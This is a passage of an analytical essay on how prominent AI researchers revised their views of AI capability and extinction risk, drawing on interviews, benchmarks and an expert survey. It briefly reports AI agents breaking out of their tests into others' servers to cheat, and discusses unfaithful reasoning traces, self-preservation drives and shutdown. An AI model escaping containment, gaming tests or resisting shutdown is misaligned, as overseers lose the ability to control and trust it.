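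By April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* had gone much further in acknowledging what AI can do. The report, which names Chollet as benchmark designer, accepts that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. It holds that reasoning models can automate any field in which they have enough background knowledge and a program can check the answers exactly. But it denies that they adapt to new fields as people do, and it says machines that could produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" are well out of reach.

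According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said in the spring that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI. Astra improved on it rapidly within six months, so by his own standard the progress was real. It doesn't follow that Astra is AGI, which the foundation defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. Chollet also has a stricter test. He wrote in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC-AGI-3 was such a task in March, but it's much less clear that it still was in September.

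Nothing in this record concerns risk, and a puzzle score can't settle his 2017 argument about self-improvement.

### Karpathy and Carlini on coding agents

In the October 2025 interview where he described the march of nines, Karpathy also said AGI was about a decade away. He had found coding agents of little use when writing nanochat, a small chatbot built from scratch, because his code didn't look like the code most common in their training data.

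Three months later, in January 2026, he reported on X that he had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself in November to leaving about 80% to agents in December. He called it the biggest change to how he works in about two decades of programming. In February he added that coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically had worked since. In May he joined Anthropic. Shapira says in *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius* that the job is to work on recursive self-improvement, but Shapira hosts a show called Doom Debates and isn't a neutral reporter.

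Karpathy changed his view of what AI could do because of his own work, not a test. He gave no new date for AGI in those posts, and he didn't need to. A programmer who reads the code can make good use of an agent that is 90 or 99 percent reliable, but Karpathy's estimate of a decade was for systems that could work without the programmer.

Nicholas Carlini, who became known for breaking the defenses of machine learning systems, moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025. He was more uncertain than skeptical about language models. In March 2025 he wrote that he had very wide error bars, and that he wouldn't be surprised if the models outperformed most experts within three to five years, or if they stalled well before that.

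In February 2026, Carlini set 16 copies of Claude to write a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. They produced about 100,000 lines for roughly $20,000 in computing, and the compiler could compile the Linux kernel. Carlini wrote that he hadn't expected this to be possible so early in 2026. The task suited the copies of Claude because compilers come with large sets of tests, and they could compare their output with that of an existing compiler. He was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never checked, which is a worry about security, a subject he knows well, rather than a forecast of extinction.

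### Kambhampati and Mitchell on reasoning

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, had argued for years that language models can't plan and only retrieve plans that resemble ones they have seen. His group's test asks for a series of moves that rearranges a stack of blocks. A second version keeps the same logic but gives the moves unrelated names, so that remembering block puzzles doesn't help. When he and two colleagues tried o1 in September 2024, it solved 98% of the plain problems and 53% of the disguised ones. The best ordinary language model had solved 63% and less than 5%.

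They called this a "quantum improvement" but added that o1 did much worse on longer plans. Kambhampati has changed his view of what the models can do, but not of how they do it. In 2025 his group trained small models on worked solutions whose intermediate steps were wrong or belonged to a different problem, and the models did about as well as those trained on correct steps. He concludes that people shouldn't treat the text a model writes before its answer as a record of its thinking.

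Kambhampati's skepticism about reasoning is, if anything, an argument against optimism about controlling AI. If a model's written steps don't reflect how it reached its answer, its developers can't rely on reading them to catch a bad intention. Many readers take his skepticism as a reason to worry less, but if an AI system finds a working plan, it has that plan whether or not we call the process reasoning.

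Melanie Mitchell revised her view in a similar way. In 2023 she and her colleagues tested GPT-4 on simplified ARC puzzles, each built around one concept such as "inside" or "above". GPT-4 solved 33% of them, and people solved 91%. When her group returned to these puzzles with reasoning models in 2025, o3 was about as accurate as people when it received the grids as text. Accuracy fell sharply when the grids were given as images. The models also did worse when asked to state the rule behind each answer. They often gave a rule that worked by accident, for instance one that used the numbers standing for the colors.

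Mitchell accepted the scores but disputed what they measured. The accidental rules are shortcuts, like the hospital markers in the X-rays, and they are a good reason to expect failures on unfamiliar puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 makes such rules less useful, because a player who has misunderstood a game will usually get stuck on a later level. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. It would be interesting to use Mitchell's method to check whether those rules capture the intended concepts.

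### Aaronson

Scott Aaronson is the clearest example of someone whose stated estimate of the risk went up. He is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and he was spending a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety when Filan (2023) interviewed him. He is a practitioner only in a loose sense, because he doesn't build AI systems for a living.

In March 2023 Aaronson gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity. In October 2026 he put the chance of doom at 5–50%, depending on how doom is defined.

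The 2% was his estimate for a narrow question and the 50% for his broadest, so they don't show that his estimate of extinction rose from 2% to 50%. The 50% covers "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves" in which AI plays a causal role. That role no longer has to be central, so a war that people start over AI might count, and doom needn't mean that everybody dies. If the 5% is for the narrowest of his definitions, which is only a guess, his estimate of extinction rose from 2% to 5%.

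Aaronson has been open about the evidence that impressed him. In September 2025, when AI had just helped him with a proof in his own field, he compared the experience to working with a graduate student, and thought AI almost certainly couldn't yet write a whole research paper (quoted in Willison, 2025). Eleven months later, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, he noted that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten more open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. He expected this to be the last year of research in those fields "in the style we've known it".

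Some of Aaronson's readers thought he was too easily impressed. The result he liked best concerned how many steps any method must take to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers. Two commenters objected that OpenAI's model had mostly applied a decades-old method, and that mathematicians already had stronger results for other formulas. Aaronson asked why, in that case, nobody had done it when the problem had been famous for so long. One of the critics granted that the work wasn't trivial and would have been science fiction a year earlier. Even if the theorem is modest, that concession is enough to support the point about capability.

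The same post mentions the AI agents that had broken out of their tests and into other people's servers, which Aaronson called exactly what "the rationalists were ridiculed for predicting". He took some comfort that they had broken out only to cheat on the tests and that nobody had died, and he doubted that this was literally humanity's last year. He now had evidence that AI was getting powerful and that its developers couldn't always contain it, and he gave more weight to the risk afterwards, though he had never put it below 1%.

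### Those who held firm

In September 2026, after OpenAI claimed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, the developer of 15.ai called it "awesome" but said he didn't buy the doomsday hype around it. He said his p(doom) hadn't changed much and was still below 1%.

LeCun conceded more on capability but just as little on risk. 박 reports that at the October event in Seoul, LeCun made an exception for mathematics and software in his claim that AI only replays existing knowledge. He also dismissed AI taking over the world as science fiction and argued against slowing development. He gave no new probability and hasn't withdrawn his figure of less than 0.01%, which dates from before the first reasoning model.

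| Person | Earlier view | Later view | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet | Language models set AGI back (June 2024) | o3 is a breakthrough but not AGI (December 2024) | Capability |
| Kambhampati | Language models can't plan | o1 is a large improvement (September 2024) | Capability, in part |
| Mitchell | GPT-4 far behind people on abstraction (2023) | o3 about as accurate in text, often by shortcuts (2025) | Capability, in part |
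| Karpathy | Coding agents of little use to him (October 2025) | Agents write most of his code (January 2026) | Capability |
| Carlini | Very unsure how far models will go (March 2025) | Surprised by a compiler so early (February 2026) | Capability and its timing |
| Aaronson | 2%, extinction (March 2023) | 5–50%, several kinds of doom (October 2026) | Risk, and the question |
| Developer of 15.ai | Below 1% | Below 1% (September 2026) | Nothing |
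| LeCun | Below 0.01% (reported April 2024) | No new figure; excepts mathematics and software (October 2026) | Capability, in part |

### Whether they moved as their arguments require

A model's proof of a theorem or high score on a puzzle test is evidence about B, the chance that somebody builds AI able to overpower humanity. It should therefore raise capability skeptics' estimates but hardly change those of controllability optimists.

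The developer of 15.ai behaved as that predicts. He is optimistic because he expects people to intervene, so a proof about fluids gave him no reason to change his estimate. The break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of evidence that should have mattered to him, and it was already public when he gave his figure. Either he thinks people intervened successfully, which is defensible, or he didn't consider the break-in.

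LeCun is harder to excuse. He considers language models both unsafe and a dead end, but each field he concedes to them makes it less certain that they are a dead end. His estimate of the risk from them should therefore have risen somewhat, unless he has found a new reason to trust them. If his estimate was very small to begin with, the total could still be below 0.01%, but he hasn't made that argument.

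We can't tell whether most of the other practitioners raised their estimates of extinction risk. Chollet, Kambhampati and Mitchell came to think models were more capable, which should mean a somewhat higher risk, other things being equal, but none of them had published a probability of extinction to compare with a later one. Karpathy and Carlini hadn't based a near-zero estimate on the weakness of coding agents, so it would be wrong to say they once concluded from experience that extinction was impossible and later changed their minds.

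Evidence since late 2024 has changed many opinions about AI's abilities, but neither of the two people here who gave an estimate below 1% has raised it above 1%. Both rely mainly on the expectation that people will keep control, which news about abilities barely affects. A less charitable reading is that no result would have changed their minds.

### Who announces a change of mind

People write essays about changing their minds far more often than about still believing what they believed last year. Borretti's (2026) blog post *The Education of a Doomer*, for example, explains how he went from being excited about AI to being "extremely concerned", and goes through his old beliefs about economics, alignment and control one at a time.

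This can greatly distort what an observer sees. Suppose 1,000 practitioners had low estimates in 2024 and 50 of them have since become worried. If 40% of the worried ones announce it, and 2% of the other 950 say they haven't changed, observers will see 20 announcements of a change and 19 of no change. About half the group will seem to have become worried, when only 5% have.

Other biases could work in the opposite direction. A well-known skeptic may give up a position quietly to protect their reputation, and an engineer whose employer sells AI may prefer to keep new worries private. Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that some previously skeptical observers had "partially changed tune", but didn't name them. Employment also makes the cases here harder to interpret. Karpathy and Carlini both joined Anthropic, where they can see more of the newest models than outsiders, but people who expect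 a lot from AI are also more likely to take a job there.

The eight people in the table were chosen because they are prominent and talk in public, so counting them doesn't show what the profession as a whole thinks. Measuring how many practitioners have changed their minds would require asking the same people the same question every year, including people who never post about AI. The wording would have to stay fixed, because someone could answer 2% to a question about extinction and 50% to a question about something else without having changed their mind.

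## Why the same technical knowledge leads to opposite estimates

Hinton and Bengio changed their minds about AI's dangers in early 2023, more than a year before the first reasoning model. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and GPT-4 followed in March. LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them, did not change his mind. In June 2023 he called talk of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", according to Digital Trends.

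### What Hinton and Bengio changed their minds about

Hinton left Google that spring. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, Fortune (2023) reported. But he had worried about control as early as 2015, when, according to the New Statesman, he remarked that less intelligent things don't have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. At the time he didn't expect AI to match the brain before 2070. Asked why he hadn't been alarmed already, he said people care much more about what will happen in their children's lifetime. So the main change was in his timeline. Since a machine built in 2070 could still kill everyone by 2100, his estimate of the extinction risk this century may have risen much less than his alarm.

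Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that two features of language models had impressed Hinton. The first was that they seemed to know about a thousand times as much as a person, despite having far fewer connections. Hinton estimated that ChatGPT has roughly one trillion connections and the brain has 100 trillion, which would mean ChatGPT holds 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection. The second was that copies of a model can pass on what they learn directly, while people have to explain it in words. Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, puts human speech at 39 bits per second. An ordinary one-gigabit network link is about 25 million times faster.

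LeCun draws the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. A language model is trained on thousands of times as many words as a person hears, so it's no surprise that it knows more. Hinton is impressed by how much the model stores in each connection, while LeCun is struck by how little it learns from each example. Both can be right, and neither observation shows how close a model is to being able to overpower people.

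Bengio changed his mind about both the timing of human-level AI and its safety. In a 2017 TED talk, he urged people to "set aside your fears" because machines were still very far from a two-year-old's grasp of the world. By his own account, he first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although its developers had probably changed little besides the amount of computing power and data. He had thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries" away, but by August 2023 he expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He had also read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. In terms of B × L × E, he raised both B, at least for the near future, and L.

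### Why LeCun didn't follow them

LeCun tweeted that Hinton "only started thinking about these things a couple of months ago", which isn't quite true, given Hinton's remark from 2015. LeCun was more accurate when he added that Hinton hadn't previously thought machines were close to human level. LeCun himself thought they still weren't, because they were "missing something big", an understanding of how the world works.

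Hinton told the New Statesman that the root of his disagreement with LeCun was whether ChatGPT understands what it says. Hinton thinks it does. LeCun believed that a system has to act on the physical world to understand it. Hinton replied that astrophysicists understand black holes without being able to act on them. This only partly answers LeCun, because astrophysicists spend years handling ordinary objects before they study black holes.

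By 2026 this dispute explained much less of the gap between them. Bengio's 2023 forecast covers 2028 to 2043. In January 2026 LeCun predicted human-level AI within about ten years, which falls inside that range, though he expects a different design to get there. Yet LeCun's estimate of extinction risk is still at least a thousand times lower than Hinton's 10–20%, and most of the remaining disagreement is about control.

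Both sides also cite experience on that question. LeCun relies on engineers' record with machines such as jets, while Bengio told the New Statesman that "the whole experience in deep learning" shows how hard it is to write objectives without loopholes. Although both have worked in the same field since the 1980s, LeCun stresses that people eventually fix such faults and Bengio stresses that the faults come back in new forms.

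### Experience with products

Michael I. Jordan complains that the people who worry about AI haven't developed products for real customers. If he is right, the kind of work people do would explain the split. In his interview with Cerf, he also said Hinton had never created a company that offers real services. He called Bengio "a little different" because Bengio works directly on safety.

The complaint fits Coxon poorly. He wrote in his resignation post that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reproduces the post. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) describes him as a reported core contributor to GPT-4o, which millions of people used through ChatGPT. Jordan also said that people who resign in this way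 already have their stock options, but according to Free Press Journal, Coxon left Anthropic two months before his equity vested and became his to keep.

LeCun doesn't fit Jordan's pattern well either. In Unsupervised Learning's interview *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), he said that he had no technical influence on Llama, the language model that Meta released while he was its chief AI scientist. Coxon has therefore probably done more work on training leading language models than LeCun. LeCun has far more experience of machine learning in general, and none of this makes Coxon right. But if hands-on experience with leading language models reliably lowered people's estimates of extinction risk, we would expect Coxon to be less worried than LeCun.

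*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon and added that the company had no plan yet. Jordan could fairly discount Hubinger's view, since people who worry about extinction are more likely to choose alignment jobs.

A better version of Jordan's explanation is that people in different jobs see different evidence. Roger Grosse, a colleague of Hinton's at the University of Toronto, told the New Statesman that AI systems improve in "extremely regular ways" as developers add computing power and data. Someone who trains models sees this steady improvement, while someone who maintains a product gets customers' complaints and spends the week dealing with many rare failures. Each could be right about their own work and still misjudge how soon AI will become powerful enough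 to be dangerous. Neither gets much evidence about whether people would lose control of it.

### What researchers have read

Another explanation is that unworried researchers don't know the arguments. Field also tested this in his survey of 111 experts, recruited mostly from people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The experts rated how well they knew four machine learning concepts and four AI safety concepts, and how far they agreed with nine statements. The group columns give average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

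| Statement, abridged | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
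| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found both a "controllable tool" cluster of beliefs and an "uncontrollable agent" cluster. People with the "agent" beliefs thought that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. People with the "tool" beliefs tended to want AGI sooner and to know less about AI safety.

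These clusters group statements and don't divide respondents neatly into two camps. Field's diagram links two statements if their correlation is at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents must hold mixed views, since 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstate them, which means at least one in five agreed with both.

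Most respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals have reason to seek the same means. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, 16% knew a little about it, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. Among academics, 70% had little or no familiarity with it.

Some of this is unfamiliarity with jargon, since 43% were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, a textbook idea in machine learning. 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, but only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, so some respondents had evidently accepted a similar idea without knowing its name.

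Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29% thought future AI would be a tool without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. The gap was wider for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15% thought people could always switch AI off, compared with 41% of the others, but that 15% is only three or four people. Across the whole sample, familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

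The comparison between professions relies on even fewer people. The averages for the ten or so safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. By the same reasoning, 14 people from industry probably did. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which attracts people who already worry about AI. They would also know the field's terms, so this small group could explain part of the correlation between knowledge and concern.

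The survey can't settle Jordan's claim either, because it included so few people from industry. Industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to say that people overstate the risks, but slightly less inclined to trust the off switch. The gap on the first statement was 0.3 points, smaller than its standard error of about 0.36.

Correlations can't show whether reading about AI safety makes people worry or worried people read more about it. But the survey also included an experiment, in which Field randomly gave each participant a short text to read. It was either a piece by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, one of two other warnings about technology, or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to establish an effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the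 hope that skeptics will change their minds once they see the argument.

Unfamiliarity with the arguments for AI risk may explain why many ordinary researchers are unconcerned, but it can't explain the split between the three prizewinners. Bengio read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible* in 2019 and, by his account, followed the argument about losing control. He still thought AI research was on a good course until ChatGPT made the danger seem near. LeCun has debated these arguments in public for years, so he doesn't reject them out of ignorance.

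### A field that learned to distrust big claims

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, attributes researchers' lack of concern about extinction to the field's history. When he entered the field, he assumed they must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years, he wrote in *Facing ai extinction* (April 2023), he believed the main reasons were "cultural and historical". Several waves of hype had ended in disappointment by 2012. Most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they replicated human intelligence, and worked on specific tasks such as driving. When outsiders raised the question again, Krueger argued, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction.

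In 1973 a report for the British government described a "pronounced feeling of disappointment" with AI, and funding cuts followed. Grosse told the New Statesman that for most of his 17-year career it hardly made sense to talk about human-level AI. Someone trained in such a field would learn to associate long-range claims with people who didn't know the work. For decades, distrusting such claims was sensible and saved researchers from many embarrassing forecasts.

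But you can't use the rule to tell which claims are false, and it becomes misleading once the technology starts to work. It also doesn't separate the three prizewinners, since Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all worked on neural networks while most of the field dismissed them, Hinton for decades. If anything, the experience taught Hinton to trust his intuition over his colleagues' opinions. He may be right to do so, but his being right about neural networks doesn't mean he is right about extinction.

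People who worry about AI extinction have their own culture too. Jordan describes young employees around Berkeley who meet "a bit like in Parisian cafés in the 1920s" to discuss grand ideas about AI. Someone who works there constantly hears the argument that AI could cause extinction, much as Krueger's colleagues constantly heard that it was nonsense. In either place, agreement among friends is weak evidence, because they may have picked up the opinion from each other.

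### Money, power and self-image

LeCun has his own explanation for why others are alarmed. At the VivaTech fair in Paris, he complained of a "superiority complex" in the idea that only a few people can control AI, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He has also accused leading companies of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that would protect them from competitors. In a 2024 interview, he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. On this view, people who want to restrict access to AI for safety reasons make that danger worse.

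Astral Codex Ten answers that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to protect. Dario Amodei took part in a long debate about the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI. This is strong evidence that they didn't invent the danger to sell products. It is weaker evidence about the rules they now propose, since a sincerely worried executive can still prefer the rules that hurt competitors most.

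The blog also claims that experts without ties to AI companies are "just as concerned". The AI Impacts survey it cites shows that concern is common among academics but doesn't compare them with company staff. Hinton, whom the blog counts as independent of the big companies, worked at Google for a decade before he spoke out.

LeCun has commercial interests too. He runs a company, worth $3 billion according to Astral Codex Ten, that is developing an alternative to language models. Government restrictions on the open release of AI models would also obstruct Tapestry, the open-source project he promotes. But he gave his estimate of less than 0.01% while he worked at Meta, so his new company can't be the reason for it. Meta also had a stake in the question, because it released Llama for others to download.

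Researchers also have a motive that doesn't involve money. Bengio writes that it's painful to think your life's work might be very destructive, and that people therefore look for comfort in reassuring arguments. Jordan suspects that those who resign have the opposite motive, because he thinks quitting lets them feel virtuous and important. Both motives probably exist, but the one Bengio describes should affect far more people, since most AI researchers stay in their jobs and few become famous by quitting.

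Coxon's lost equity is good evidence that he means what he says, but not that he is right, just as LeCun's investment in his own company doesn't make him wrong. Whether either man's experience is a good guide depends on what it could have taught him.

### When experience produces good intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent years on opposite sides of a dispute about expert intuition. Kahneman had studied its errors, and Klein its successes. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The situation has to be regular enough to be predictable, and the expert needs enough opportunity to learn those regularities. They added that an expert's feeling of confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

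The first condition doesn't require certainty. Poker involves a lot of luck, but a good move reliably improves a player's chances, so players can develop skill. The second condition depends on feedback, which should be immediate and accurate, according to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*.

Practitioners meet both conditions when they judge how current systems will fail. Suppose an engineer makes ten predictions a week about whether a model will cope with some new input, and usually learns the answer the same day. In ten years, the engineer gets feedback on about 5,000 predictions. If this engineer says an agent isn't ready to handle refunds unattended, the company should take that judgment seriously.

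Feedback is slower for forecasts a few years ahead, and their record is mixed. The people who worked on self-driving cars were right that Christiano's forecast was too optimistic. But AI has also surprised Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who know the technology as well as anyone. Hinton didn't expect it to match the brain before 2070, and Bengio thought it would take decades to pass for a human in conversation, as the Turing test requires. LeCun's 2023 bet against language models isn't going well.

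Extinction meets neither condition, since nobody has yet seen an AI system able to overpower humanity. Humanity's survival is also weak evidence about the risk. If someone claimed that the risk was a steady 10% per decade, humanity would have to survive for 284 years before its survival was less than 5% likely under that claim.

This applies equally to the worried side. When Hinton told the New Statesman "My intuition is: we're toast", he had no feedback to correct that intuition. He seemed to know this, since in the same conversation he described it as a realm "where we have no experience" and said he wasn't confident of his conclusions. Coxon learned a great deal about pretraining at two leading companies, but he couldn't learn from any of his training runs how often a superintelligence would kill everyone.

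Bengio makes a similar point. He writes that AI researchers are used to running many controlled experiments before they draw a conclusion, but here they have to make an "out-of-distribution projection", a prediction about conditions unlike those they have data on. He adds that models fitted to the same data can disagree strongly where the data leave a lot of uncertainty. Researchers with the same training may differ for the same reason. What they have seen doesn't determine what they should expect from machines more capable than people, so they also rely on other assumptions, for example about whether ChatGPT understands anything or whether engineers always catch up in the end.

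Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuitions, though, and LeCun and Bengio also offer arguments. An argument can be sound even if the person making it has never had any feedback on the conclusion. LeCun claims that guardrails will hold as systems become more capable, while Bengio claims that the systems will find ways around them. Researchers can test both claims on systems too weak to kill anyone and get an answer within weeks. They would still have to argue that the result carries over to stronger systems, but other people could check that argument without trusting anyone's intuitions.
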